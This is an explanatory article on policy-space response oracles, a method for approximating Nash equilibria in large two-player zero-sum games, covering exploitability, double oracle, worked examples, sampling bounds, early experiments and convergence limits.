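# Policy-space response oracles: approximating equilibria in two-player games, and starting best responses from a pre-trained policy

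## What does it mean to solve a two-player game that is too large to write down?

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a method for finding approximate equilibria in two-player games that are too large to write down. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* to combine game theory with machine learning. A policy is a complete rule for playing a game, giving an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the player can recognise. PSRO repeatedly trains a new policy against a mixture of earlier ones, adds it to the collection, and recomputes the mixture. Training takes most of the computing time, so some researchers now start each training run from a pre-trained policy.

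In this literature, solving a game means finding policies that form an equilibrium or come within a measured distance of one.

### Zero-sum games and their equilibria

A two-player game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, so that whatever one wins the other loses. When each player makes a single choice without seeing the other's, one table describes the whole game. In this payoff matrix the rows are the first player's options, the columns are the second player's, and each entry is the payoff to the first player. Here is rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss:

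| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A player who picks one row without randomizing uses a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the rows, such as playing rock half the time and paper half the time. Its payoff is the expected value over both players' random choices.

A best response is a strategy that earns the highest expected payoff against a given opponent. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by deviating alone (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024, *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*), which means that each strategy is a best response to the other. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players choose each option with equal probability (Yang and Wang, 2020, *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from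 Game Theoretical Perspective*). No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because at least one player could always do better by switching.

Every game with finitely many strategies has an equilibrium, but in zero-sum games an equilibrium also carries a guarantee. Write u(x, y) for the first player's expected payoff, let (x\*, y\*) be an equilibrium, and let v = u(x\*, y\*). The second player wants this payoff to be low, and y\* is already a best response to x\*, so no other reply can push it below v:

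u(x\*, y) ≥ v for every y.

A first player who plays x\* therefore gets at least v on average against any opponent, even one who knows x\* in advance. By the same argument, a second player who plays y\* holds the first player to at most v on average. v is called the value of the game and is the same at every equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, it is zero.

The guarantee depends on the zero-sum condition. Yang and Wang use the example of two cars at a crossing, where each driver can yield or rush. This game has two pure equilibria, one for each driver going first, and if the drivers follow different ones, they may both rush and crash. In a zero-sum game, the players don't need to agree on an equilibrium, because any equilibrium strategy secures the value for its player whatever the opponent does. However, an equilibrium strategy may earn less than other strategies against a weak opponent.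 Against someone who always plays rock, equal mixing earns 0 on average, while paper earns 1 every time.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Algorithms for large games rarely reach an exact equilibrium, so researchers measure how much each player could still gain by switching to a best response. Let π = (π₁, π₂) be the two players' policies, uᵢ the payoff to player i, and bᵢ a best response to the opponent's policy. The possible gains are

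δ₁ = u₁(b₁, π₂) − u₁(π₁, π₂) and δ₂ = u₂(π₁, b₂) − u₂(π₁, π₂).

The two usual measures combine them as follows:

NashConv(π) = δ₁ + δ₂

Exploitability(π) = (δ₁ + δ₂) / 2 = [u₁(b₁, π₂) + u₂(π₁, b₂)] / 2

The last step works because the two current payoffs cancel in a zero-sum game. Both measures are zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019) give both formulas in *OpenSpiel*, which describes a standard software library for research on games. With two players, NashConv is twice exploitability because it sums the players' gains instead of averaging them.

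Papers differ in what they call "exploitability". The 2017 paper that introduced PSRO uses the word for the sum. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), which tried to reproduce earlier results, settled on the average because the original papers had sometimes reported one and sometimes the other. Two published curves may therefore differ by a factor of two only because one shows the sum and the other the average.

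Suppose both players of rock-paper-scissors choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Their expected payoffs are zero. A player who switched to always playing paper would earn ½ against the opponent's rock and lose ¼ against scissors, a gain of ¼. NashConv is then ½ and exploitability ¼. If both always played rock, exploitability would be 1, the worst possible in this game.

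In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) interpret exploitability as the expected winnings of a worst-case opponent who plays half the games in each seat. When exploitability is zero, no opponent can do better than break even on average, even if the rules favour one seat, as they often do. In phantom tic-tac-toe, for example, where the players cannot see each other's marks, the first player's equilibrium payoff is about 0.67 on a scale where a certain win is 1.

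A small positive NashConv still gives a guarantee, though a weaker one. A best response to π₂ always earns the first player at least v, and NashConv is the gap between that payoff and the least that π₁ can earn. So π₁ earns at least v minus NashConv against any opponent. Rudolph and colleagues add that in complex games, even policies with low but non-zero exploitability tend to beat opponents reliably in practice.

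### Many moves and hidden information

Most games of interest last many moves. Game theorists represent such a game as a tree, in which every node is a history of the moves so far, every branch is an action, and every end point has a payoff. Chance events, such as dealing cards, have their own nodes, whose branches have fixed probabilities.

Information sets represent hidden information. An information set contains all the histories that the player about to move cannot tell apart, and a policy must behave the same way in all of them. In Kuhn poker, a toy game with only a Jack, a Queen and a King, a player who holds the Jack does not know whether the opponent has the Queen or the King, so both possibilities belong to one information set. Information sets can also represent simultaneous moves. In rock-paper-scissors, the first player can write down a choice and lay the paper face down before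 the second player chooses. The second player then moves without knowing the first player's choice, so all three possible choices belong to one information set.

In chess or Go, every information set contains a single history, so a pure-strategy equilibrium always exists. Hidden information generally removes that guarantee, and players have to randomise.

In principle, a sequential game can still be written as a matrix. Each row is a deterministic policy, a complete plan that fixes one action at every information set. In Kuhn poker, each player has six information sets with two actions at each, which gives 2⁶ = 64 plans. The matrix is therefore 64 by 64, and each entry is the average payoff over the possible deals. Policies that randomise separately at each information set don't need extra rows, because as long as players remember everything they have seen and done, such a policy is equivalent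 to drawing one row at random before play and following it to the end.

Each additional information set multiplies the number of rows, and even one can have an unmanageable number of moves. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Large-Scale Pursuit-Evasion Games Using Pre-trained Strategies*, study games in which police units under one command chase a fugitive through a street map. Li and colleagues point out that six pursuers on a map whose junctions have up to 13 neighbours have up to 13⁶ joint moves, or about 4.8 million, in one information set. For just two such information sets, there can be about 23 trillion possible plans.

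The sequence form is a more compact encoding whose size grows only in proportion to the game tree. It lets linear programming solve games whose matrix would be too large. But game trees can also become too large for any computer. Rudolph and colleagues count about 20 billion states in phantom tic-tac-toe, which is played on nine squares, and Yang and Wang report more than 6 × 10¹⁶¹ information sets in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

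When neither the matrix nor the tree fits in memory, we can still simulate the game. A program can apply the rules, play two policies against each other thousands of times and average the results. This estimates one entry of the matrix without writing down the rest. Wellman and colleagues survey the empirical approach to game theory, which starts from such estimates.

Size also makes the quality of a solution hard to check. Computing exact exploitability requires an exact best response, which means going through the entire tree. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) instead trains an opponent to do as well as it can against the policy being evaluated. The opponent's true winnings give a lower bound on exploitability, since an exact best response would win at least as much. This bound can be informative even for strong policies. For example, the method learned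 to exploit an agent trained with AlphaZero, DeepMind's algorithm for board games. Exact figures remain the norm where the tree is small enough. *NashDreamer* (2026) reports NashConv values from dynamic programming over the full game tree, and Rudolph and colleagues released code that computes exploitability in 30 to 90 seconds for five games with millions of information sets each.

### Learning a best response by trial and error

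Reinforcement learning is the usual tool for finding a best response in a game of this size. A learner acts in an environment, observes the results, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy to make actions that led to high total reward more likely. The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The learner does not need to know these probabilities, because it can estimate what it needs from experience. Some algorithms estimate the long-run reward of each action in each state and choose the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly to increase expected reward. In large problems, a neural network represents the policy, which lets the learner apply experience from one situation to similar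 ones.

This model allows only one decision-maker. With two learners, each one's environment changes whenever the other adapts, and many algorithms lose their convergence guarantees. Fixing the opponent's policy removes this problem, because the opponent's moves then follow set probabilities and the learner can treat them as part of the environment. Lanctot and colleagues use this fact in their 2017 paper. Against fixed opponents, a best response is the solution of a single-agent problem, so any reinforcement-learning algorithm can search for it. The same holds if the opponent draws one of several fixed policies at the start of each game, provided the learner can use its past observations as evidence of which policy it is facing.

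This reduction has two limits. Training stops after a finite time, so it usually produces only an approximate best response. Even an exact best response may not be a good policy. A single-agent problem always has a deterministic solution, so an algorithm may well return one, but the equilibrium of a game with hidden information may require randomising.

### Why chasing the latest opponent can go in circles

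The simplest way to use such a learner is to train it against the current opponent, make the result the new opponent, and repeat. *InnateCoder* (2025) describes this procedure, iterated best response, as perhaps the simplest form of self-play, the family of methods in which a program improves by playing against versions of itself. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first policy always plays rock, the best response is always paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each new policy beats the previous one by the largest possible margin, but after three steps the learner is back at rock, and exploitability has stayed at its maximum throughout.

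This happens because "beats" is not transitive in this game. In a transitive game, as *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it, a policy that beats a second policy also beats everything the second one beats. Policies can then be ranked, so beating the latest opponent is progress, but in a non-transitive game it may not be. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) warns that self-play can run through a series of agents, getting better against one opponent and worse against another, without improving overall.

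Rock-paper-scissors is close to typical among games with random payoffs. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) studies players who take turns switching to a pure best response. Play always ends in a repeating loop, and it settles down only if the loop is a single pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, called a pure equilibrium. For a random zero-sum game with n strategies per player, the expected number of pure equilibria is (n!)² / (2n − 1)!. Ties have probability zero, so there is at most one, and the formula also gives the probability that one exists. That probability is 30% for n = 3 and about 1 in 9,200 for n = 10, so convergence needs some special reason. These figures are a poor guide to how often cycling would occur in poker or a street chase, because games that people actually play have far more structure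 than a table of random numbers.

Taking smaller learning steps does not solve the problem by itself. Rudolph and colleagues explain that when two players gradually adjust mixed strategies by policy gradients, the process generally cycles, diverges or becomes chaotic unless something else stabilises it.

One remedy is to keep the earlier opponents. Fictitious play, which George Brown published in 1951, computes each best response against the average of all previous policies instead of the latest one. The responses may keep changing, but in two-player zero-sum games the exploitability of their average falls towards zero. In rock-paper-scissors, that average approaches an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors, against which every reply has an expected payoff of zero.

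## How does PSRO build its populations, round by round?

Fictitious play gives every past policy equal weight, including early ones that later policies beat easily. The double oracle algorithm instead chooses new weights each round by solving the small game made up of the strategies found so far. PSRO extends this algorithm to games where a computer can only simulate play and learn from it.

### The double oracle algorithm

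*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced double oracle for a robot that has to cross a mapped building while avoiding sensors. An adversary places the sensors without seeing the robot's route, and the robot cannot detect them. The game can therefore be written as a matrix, with a row for every route and a column for every sensor placement. Each entry is the cost to the robot, which rises with the distance it travels and the time it spends in a sensor's view.

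The robot has far too many routes to list, but finding the best one against a known opponent is easy. Given the probability of each placement, every spot on the map has an expected penalty, and a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the route to the goal with the lowest total penalty. The adversary can find its best placement by checking each one against the robot's mixture of routes. In this literature, an oracle is any procedure that returns a best response, and double oracle needs one for each player.

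The algorithm starts with one arbitrary route and one arbitrary placement. In each round it solves the restricted game, in which each player may choose only from the strategies collected so far. Linear programming finds an equilibrium mixture for each player quickly because the restricted game is small. Each player's oracle then searches the player's full set of strategies for a best response to the opponent's mixture, and the algorithm adds both responses to the restricted game.

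The best responses also bound the value of the full game, measured as a cost to the robot. The cost of the robot's best response is the lower bound, and the cost that the adversary's best response inflicts is the upper bound. The gap between them is the NashConv, which measures how far the current mixtures are from equilibrium, and the algorithm can stop once this gap falls below a chosen tolerance. If both oracles return strategies already in the restricted game, the gap is zero and the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game.

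On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, solving the whole game by linear programming took 8,713 seconds, while double oracle took 18.3. Part of that difference was due to the linear-programming software running short of memory. On the smallest problem, where memory was not an issue, linear programming took 56.8 seconds and double oracle took 1.9. Double oracle needed only 30 rounds on the larger grid, so it never had to handle more than about 30 routes and 30 placements. Finding the robot's best routes took at least 90% of double oracle's running time.

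### The PSRO loop

*Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways in which PSRO generalises double oracle. First, PSRO uses a training run as its oracle, which returns an approximate best response, because no shortest-path algorithm can find a best response in a large poker game. Second, it estimates payoffs by averaging over simulated games, because nobody can compute the exact payoff between two neural-network policies in such a game. Third, it allows the new policies to train against mixtures other than the equilibrium of the restricted game.

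The idea of a learned oracle predates PSRO. Wellman and colleagues note that in 2009 Schvartzman and Wellman used an older form of reinforcement learning, without deep neural networks, to generate bidding strategies for auctions. Lanctot and colleagues added deep learning and put several existing algorithms into one framework.

The policies that PSRO has collected for a player form that player's population. A meta-strategy is a probability distribution over a population, and a meta-solver is the rule that computes meta-strategies from the payoffs of the restricted game. With two players, the procedure is as follows:

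1. Each player starts with a population of one policy. Lanctot and colleagues begin with a policy that chooses its actions uniformly at random.
2. The program plays the first player's policy against the second player's many times and records the average payoff. This is the first entry of the payoff table.
3. The meta-solver computes a meta-strategy for each player from the table. A Nash meta-solver returns an equilibrium of the restricted game.
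4. For each player, a reinforcement-learning run trains a new policy. Before every training game, the program draws one of the opponent's policies according to the opponent's meta-strategy, and that policy plays the whole game without learning.
5. The program adds each new policy to its player's population.
6. It fills in the missing entries of the payoff table by playing the new policies against the opponent's population, including the opponent's new policy.
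7. The meta-solver computes new meta-strategies, and the loop returns to step 4 or stops.

Steps 4 to 7 make up one round. If σ₂ is the second player's meta-strategy and π₂¹, …, π₂ᵏ are the policies in that player's population, the first player's training run looks for a policy π that maximises

σ₂(1) u₁(π, π₂¹) + … + σ₂(k) u₁(π, π₂ᵏ).

The new policy has to do well on average over the whole mixture and may still lose to some of its members.

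The meta-solver determines which opponents the learner trains against. A meta-solver that puts all probability on the latest policy turns PSRO into iterated best response, and one that weights all policies equally turns it into fictitious play.

PSRO's stopping rule is less reliable than double oracle's. When an exact oracle finds no improvement, none exists, but a training run may miss one because it was too short or explored too little. Users therefore stop after a fixed number of rounds, or when the estimated gain from new responses falls below a threshold. Bighashdel and colleagues mention the term "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium" for a result that could not be improved with the available computing power. Lanctot and colleagues allowed at most 20 rounds in their poker experiments.

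In a symmetric game, where both players have the same options and payoffs, a common simplification is to use one population for both, so each round needs only one new policy. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) describes this version. The oracle also does not have to use reinforcement learning. In the same paper, a large language model writes each new policy as a program. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses an exact oracle, so that random variation in training does not affect its comparison of meta-solvers.

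Terminology varies between papers. Many call the restricted game an "empirical game" when its payoffs are estimates, and others call it a "meta-game".

### A worked example

A variant of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs and a fourth strategy, W, shows the loop at work. Paper beats Rock by 1, Scissors beats Paper by 2, and Rock beats Scissors by 3. W loses to each of the others by 1. The entries are payoffs to the row player:

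| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| **Scissors** | −3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **W** | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The game is symmetric, so one population is enough. Suppose the population starts with Rock alone, the meta-solver returns a Nash equilibrium, and the oracle is exact.

With only Rock in the population, the meta-strategy can only play Rock. The oracle compares all four replies in the full game. Against Rock, Paper earns 1, Rock 0, W −1 and Scissors −3, so the oracle returns Paper. Either player could gain 1 by switching to Paper, so exploitability is 1.

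PSRO adds Paper and records its payoff against Rock. In the restricted game with these two strategies, Paper is better than Rock whatever the opponent does, so the new meta-strategy plays Paper every time. Against Paper, Scissors earns 2, Paper earns 0, and Rock and W each earn −1. The oracle returns Scissors, and exploitability is now 2.

PSRO then adds Scissors and fills in its payoffs against Rock and Paper. The population now contains a cycle, so no single strategy is safe. Let r, p and s be the probabilities of Rock, Paper and Scissors. In a symmetric zero-sum game the value is zero, so at an equilibrium that uses all three strategies, each must earn exactly zero against the mixture:

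- Rock: −p + 3s = 0, so p = 3s
- Paper: r − 2s = 0, so r = 2s
- Scissors: −3r + 2p = 0, which holds when the other two equations do

The probabilities add up to 1, so 6s = 1. The meta-strategy is Rock with probability 1/3, Paper with probability 1/2 and Scissors with probability 1/6. W would earn −1 against this mixture, so no strategy in the full game earns more than 0. Exploitability is therefore 0, and PSRO stops.

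| Population | Meta-strategy | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, Paper | Paper | Scissors | 2 |
| Rock, Paper, Scissors | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | nothing better | 0 |

W never enters the population, so PSRO needs the payoffs of only three of the full game's six pairs of strategies. The saving is trivial here, but a large game may have an enormous number of strategies like W that are never worth adding. The oracle still has to consider W in every round, and in a large game the training run does this implicitly as it searches for a good policy. If the oracle had missed Scissors in the second round, PSRO might have stopped with a meta-strategy that always plays Paper and has an exploitability of 2.

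Exploitability rose from 1 to 2 before it fell to 0. The second meta-strategy was always to play Paper, which was an equilibrium of the restricted game because that game did not yet contain Scissors, and no other strategy in it could beat Paper. The population itself had not become worse, since a mixture of Rock with probability 1/3 and Paper with probability 2/3 would have had an exploitability of only 1/3. But finding that mixture requires information about replies outside the population.

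McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022) give a three-strategy game in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* where exploitability also rises at first from 1 to 2, when their totals are averaged over the players. They warn that because users usually stop PSRO early in large games, its final meta-strategy could be more exploitable than its first.

### Playing the final mixture

When PSRO stops, it outputs a population and a meta-strategy for each player. Before each game, a player draws one policy from their population with the probabilities given by their meta-strategy, and follows it until the game ends. In the example above, a player could roll a die and choose Rock on 1 or 2, Paper on 3, 4 or 5, and Scissors on 6.

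In a game with many moves, it is important that each player keeps to the policy drawn for the whole game. Suppose a fugitive has one policy that heads north to a bridge and another that heads south to a tunnel. A fugitive who drew a new policy at every junction might wander back and forth and reach neither. The payoff table doesn't measure such behaviour, because each entry comes from games in which each player followed a single policy throughout. The opponent may guess which policy is in use as the game goes on, but exploitability already accounts for this, because a best response can use everything its player has observed.

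Drawing a whole policy also ties together a player's choices at different information sets. In Kuhn poker, suppose one policy always bets with a Jack and always folds a Queen when the opponent bets, while another never bets with a Jack and always calls with a Queen. No mixture of these two bets half the time with a Jack and always calls with a Queen. Playing that way requires a third policy that always bets with a Jack and always calls with a Queen. *XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) avoids this restriction by using a restricted game in which a player can choose, at each information set, any action that some policy in the population takes there.

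According to *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, standard PSRO typically uses the same meta-solver to choose training opponents and to compute the meta-strategy a player finally uses. But the two meta-solvers can differ.

### How many games does the payoff table need?

Each entry of the payoff table is an average over simulated games, so it contains random error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a number of games that is always enough. If every payoff lies in a range of width c, the average of n independent games is within ε of the true expected payoff with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

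n ≥ c² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For payoffs between −1 and 1, c is 2. An error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence then requires 4 × ln(40) / 0.005, or about 2,950 games. Because ε is squared, halving the error takes four times as many games.

That figure covers a single entry. To be 95% confident that all T entries are simultaneously within 0.05, Wellman and colleagues replace ln(2/δ) with ln(2T/δ). Two populations of 20 policies each produce a table with 400 entries. Each entry then needs about 7,740 games, or 3.1 million in total. The number of games per entry grows slowly with the size of the table, so most of the increase in total games comes from the number of entries.

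Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) show in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* how the error affects the solution. If every entry is within ε of its true value, the estimated payoff of any mixture is also within ε. At an equilibrium of the estimated table, no player can raise their estimated payoff by switching to another policy in the population. The estimates may overstate a player's current payoff by up to ε and understate the payoff after switching by up to ε, so the true gain is at most 2ε. If each entry is off by at most 0.05, for example, a player can gain at most 0.1. This result covers only switches within the population, and a policy outside it might gain much more.

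The number of games required can be very large when payoffs have a wide range. Tuyls and colleagues examined a table from an early stage of a PSRO run on Leduc poker, a small research game with a six-card deck. Each player had three policies, and each entry came from 100 games. Since a player can win or lose up to 13 chips, the inequality requires about 886,000 games per entry for an error of 0.05 chips at 95% confidence. However, this is a strict target, because 0.05 chips is only 0.2% of the payoff range, whereas 0.05 would be 2.5% of a range from −1 to 1.

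Hoeffding's inequality gives a worst-case bound, and real errors are often much smaller. It uses only the range of the payoffs, so it requires the same number of games whether results vary widely or hardly at all. Wellman and colleagues describe bounds that also use the variance and require far fewer games when it is low. Even these can be pessimistic. In a small auction game with 20 simulations per entry, one such bound guaranteed only that the errors were below about 5.6, yet a player could truly gain at most 0.01 by deviating from the equilibrium of the estimated table.

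Accuracy also matters most at the end, because errors in the last round directly affect the final meta-strategy. An error in an early round only changes the mixture that the next policy trains against, and later rounds can make up for a poor choice.

Filling the table takes more games each round. When two players have k policies each, the latest policies add 2k − 1 entries. At 1,000 games per entry, that is 19,000 games when each population reaches 10 policies and 199,000 when it reaches 100, while the amount of training per round usually stays the same. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) describes these simulations as computationally demanding, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, found that the simulations took longer than training in their experiments.

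Liu and colleagues built a variant that estimates payoffs from the training games and keeps at most 30 policies. Standard PSRO took 2.6 times as long in Leduc poker and 1.8 times as long in the two-player version of Goofspiel, a bidding game with cards, so skipping the separate simulations saved roughly half the running time. Liu and colleagues used small neural networks in small games, so training took little compute. In the 2017 poker experiments, training rose from 25,000 to 250,000 games per round. At 1,000 games per entry, the payoff table in the final round would have needed only about 40,000 games and no network updates. Training tends to take more time than simulation when a game is hard to learn and PSRO runs for few rounds, but simulation can take more when a game is easy to learn and the populations grow large.

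### The first experiments

Lanctot and colleagues tested the method in 2017 on Leduc poker and laser tag. In their version of laser tag, two players move around a small grid, and each sees only the area nearby. A player who hits the other twice with a light beam scores a point and sends them back to a starting position.

In the laser-tag experiment, Lanctot and colleagues tested whether policies still work with unfamiliar partners. They trained pairs of players by independent reinforcement learning, in which both learn at the same time and each treats the other as part of the environment. They repeated this several times with different random seeds, then compared the combined reward of players who had trained together with that of players from separate runs. They did the same for policies from a parallel version of PSRO, which trains the policies of all rounds at the same time.

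| Map and method | Reward with own partner | Reward with a new partner | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest map, independent learning | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Smallest map, parallel PSRO | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Largest map, independent learning | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Largest map, parallel PSRO | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |

Independent learners adapted to the habits of one partner and did much worse with another, even though it had trained under identical conditions. PSRO greatly reduced this loss, but its agents earned slightly less reward with their original partners. In two other games on similar maps, however, collecting apples and meeting at a destination, independent learners lost at most about 2% of their reward with a new partner.

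Most of the benefit came from the first few policies. On the largest map, the loss was 24.6% with three levels of training, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten. Mixing the policies helped on the smallest map but hurt on the largest. When players used only their last policy, the loss rose from 5.5% to 14.7% on the smallest map and fell from 15.0% to 11.8% on the largest.

These results provide little evidence about equilibrium. Laser tag is not zero-sum, because a player who is hit loses no points, and the experiment measured how well policies perform with new partners rather than how much a best response could gain against those policies.

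The poker experiment did measure distance from equilibrium, because Leduc poker is small enough that NashConv can be computed exactly. Each player receives one private card, and a shared card appears between two rounds of betting. Lanctot and colleagues made learning harder by letting players attempt illegal moves for a penalty, so the policies had to learn the rules as well as a strategy.

Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO with neural fictitious self-play. PSRO reduced NashConv faster at first but then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play eventually reached a lower value. They suggest this is because neural fictitious self-play can learn precise probabilities for decisions late in a hand, while PSRO draws a whole policy at the start of the hand.

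The experiment did not isolate that cause. The limit of 20 rounds and the choice of meta-solvers may also have held PSRO back, because the meta-solvers gave every policy in the population a minimum probability, even policies that an equilibrium would not use.

PSRO's policies won more against fixed opponents than neural fictitious self-play's did, even though PSRO's were further from equilibrium. These opponents included a player who moved at random and policies from counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard algorithm for solving poker games. Lanctot and colleagues attribute this result to training against a range of opponents, which rewards a policy for recognising an opponent's weaknesses during a game and adapting to them.

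## When does PSRO reach an equilibrium, and how many rounds can it take?

In a finite zero-sum game, double oracle always reaches an exact equilibrium if its oracles return exact best responses. PSRO has a weaker guarantee because it relies on training runs and simulated payoffs. Both methods usually need few rounds in practice, but in the worst case they need far too many to be useful.

### Why double oracle ends at an equilibrium

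Let (σ₁, σ₂) be the equilibrium of the restricted game in some round, and let w = u₁(σ₁, σ₂) be the first player's payoff. No strategy in the first player's population earns more than w against σ₂, because the first player could otherwise gain by switching to it. The oracle then searches the full game for a best response b₁ to σ₂, with two possible results:

- If b₁ earns more than w, it cannot already be in the population, so the population grows.
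- If b₁ earns only w, no strategy in the full game does better than σ₁ against σ₂.

The same reasoning applies to the second player. If neither player can improve, (σ₁, σ₂) is by definition a Nash equilibrium of the full game, and the algorithm stops. Otherwise at least one population gains a new strategy, which can happen only a finite number of times. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) give a short version of this argument in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*.

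If the players have m and n strategies and start with one each, the algorithm can add at most m + n − 2 more, so it stops by round m + n − 1. In Kuhn poker, where each player has 64 deterministic policies, the limit is 127 rounds. In the worst case, the populations eventually contain every strategy, and the restricted game is then the full game.

The counting argument holds only if the oracle returns deterministic policies, because a finite game has finitely many deterministic policies but infinitely many randomised ones.

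### Approximate responses and estimated payoffs

In an ε-equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. If double oracle stops when neither player's best response gains more than ε, the result is an ε-equilibrium, and its exploitability is at most ε.

McAleer and colleagues extend this to inexact oracles in the *XDO* paper. If an oracle's response is guaranteed to earn within ε₁ of the best possible payoff and gains at most ε₂, then no policy gains more than ε₁ + ε₂.

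For a reinforcement-learning run, nobody knows ε₁, because a run that finds no improvement may have missed one that exists. Bighashdel and colleagues state that PSRO with a Nash meta-solver still converges in finite games under a weaker condition, which is that the oracle has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists. PSRO must then keep trying after failed runs. If each run had a 10% chance of finding an existing improvement, the probability of ten failures in a row would be 35%, and it would take 44 failures in a row to bring that probability below 1%. Users don't know the oracle's chance of success either.

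Errors in the payoff table add to the uncertainty. If every payoff is off by at most η, the table can hide a gain of up to 2η. Let ĝ be the estimated gain from the response that PSRO found. Then

gain from an exact best response ≤ ĝ + 2η + ε₁.

For example, if the estimated gain is 0.02 and payoff errors are at most 0.05, the bound is 0.12 + ε₁. Simulating more games reduces η but not ε₁.

*Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) proves a similar bound for games between an attacker and a defender. The bound adds the equilibrium solver's error to the effect of payoff errors, but it covers only strategies in the table, so it has no term for the oracle. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) shows that the relation also holds in the other direction. With enough samples, every equilibrium of the true game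 is very likely to be an approximate equilibrium of the estimated one, so estimation is unlikely to rule out an equilibrium completely.

### Why the number of rounds can be very large

In some games, every equilibrium uses many strategies. Suppose seven strategies form a circle, and each beats the one before it by 1, loses to the one after it by 1 and ties with the rest. If the opponent plays strategy i with probability xᵢ, strategy i earns xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ₊₁. The game is symmetric, so at equilibrium no strategy can earn more than zero, and xᵢ₋₁ ≤ xᵢ₊₁ for every i. Moving around the circle two steps at a time visits all seven strategies and returns to the start, so all seven probabilities must be equal. Double oracle therefore has to add every strategy to reach the equilibrium.

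In a circle of six strategies, an algorithm that adds only pure best responses can reach an equilibrium with five of them, because when the number of strategies is even, playing every second one with equal probability is also an equilibrium. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Self-Play PSRO*, but their claim that any such algorithm must add all six is slightly too strong.

Double oracle can also be slow when the equilibrium is a single pair of pure strategies. In a game from Zhang and Sandholm's paper, both players secretly choose a number from 0 to n − 1. The player with the larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose n − 1.

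Let M be the largest number in either population. M + 1 beats every number in both populations, and anything larger misses the chance of a two-point win, so the best response is never above M + 1. M therefore rises by at most 1 per round. Stopping before M reaches n − 1 leaves exploitability at 1 or more, because either player could win at least 1 point every time by choosing M + 1.

The players can choose their numbers one binary digit at a time, for k digits, without seeing each other's digits. This gives 2ᵏ possible numbers, but the number of states needed to describe the game grows only in proportion to k. With k = 20, there are about a million numbers. If the starting numbers are random, the larger one is on average two thirds of the way up the range, so double oracle needs roughly 350,000 rounds or more.

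This game's tree would have exponentially many nodes. Zhang and Sandholm prove a more limited result for zero-sum games with small trees. They construct a game with k decision points in which double oracle takes at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ rounds, but only if it starts from the worst policies and both the meta-solver and the oracle break every tie in the worst way. The remaining error is also small, since with k = 20 one player could still gain 0.1 on a payoff scale from −1 to 1. The proof fails if the algorithm adds only responses that raise the payoff by some minimum amount. Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether double oracle can be exponentially slow on small trees without the worst starting policies and tie-breaking.

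These are worst cases. Zhang and Sandholm note that in practice tens or hundreds of rounds are enough for strong play, even in games with too many states to list.

### Mixing whole policies and mixing actions

Sequential games can add more rounds, because PSRO mixes whole policies instead of individual actions. In another game from the *XDO* paper, the first player picks one of two boards, both players see the choice, and they play rock-paper-scissors on that board. The second player has nine deterministic policies, one for each pair of choices on the two boards.

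The second player needs only three of the nine policies: rock on both boards, paper on both and scissors on both. Playing each a third of the time guarantees a payoff of zero. But when McAleer and colleagues ran PSRO with exact best responses from random starting populations, it added all nine policies in 122 of 150 trials. PSRO chooses each best response to exploit the current opponent, without looking for a small set of policies that would work well together. With ten boards there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies.

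Extensive-form double oracle (XDO) lets players choose among the population's actions separately at each information set. If one policy plays rock on two boards and another plays paper on both, a player can then play rock on one board and paper on the other. Three policies that differ on every board provide all 59,049 combinations.

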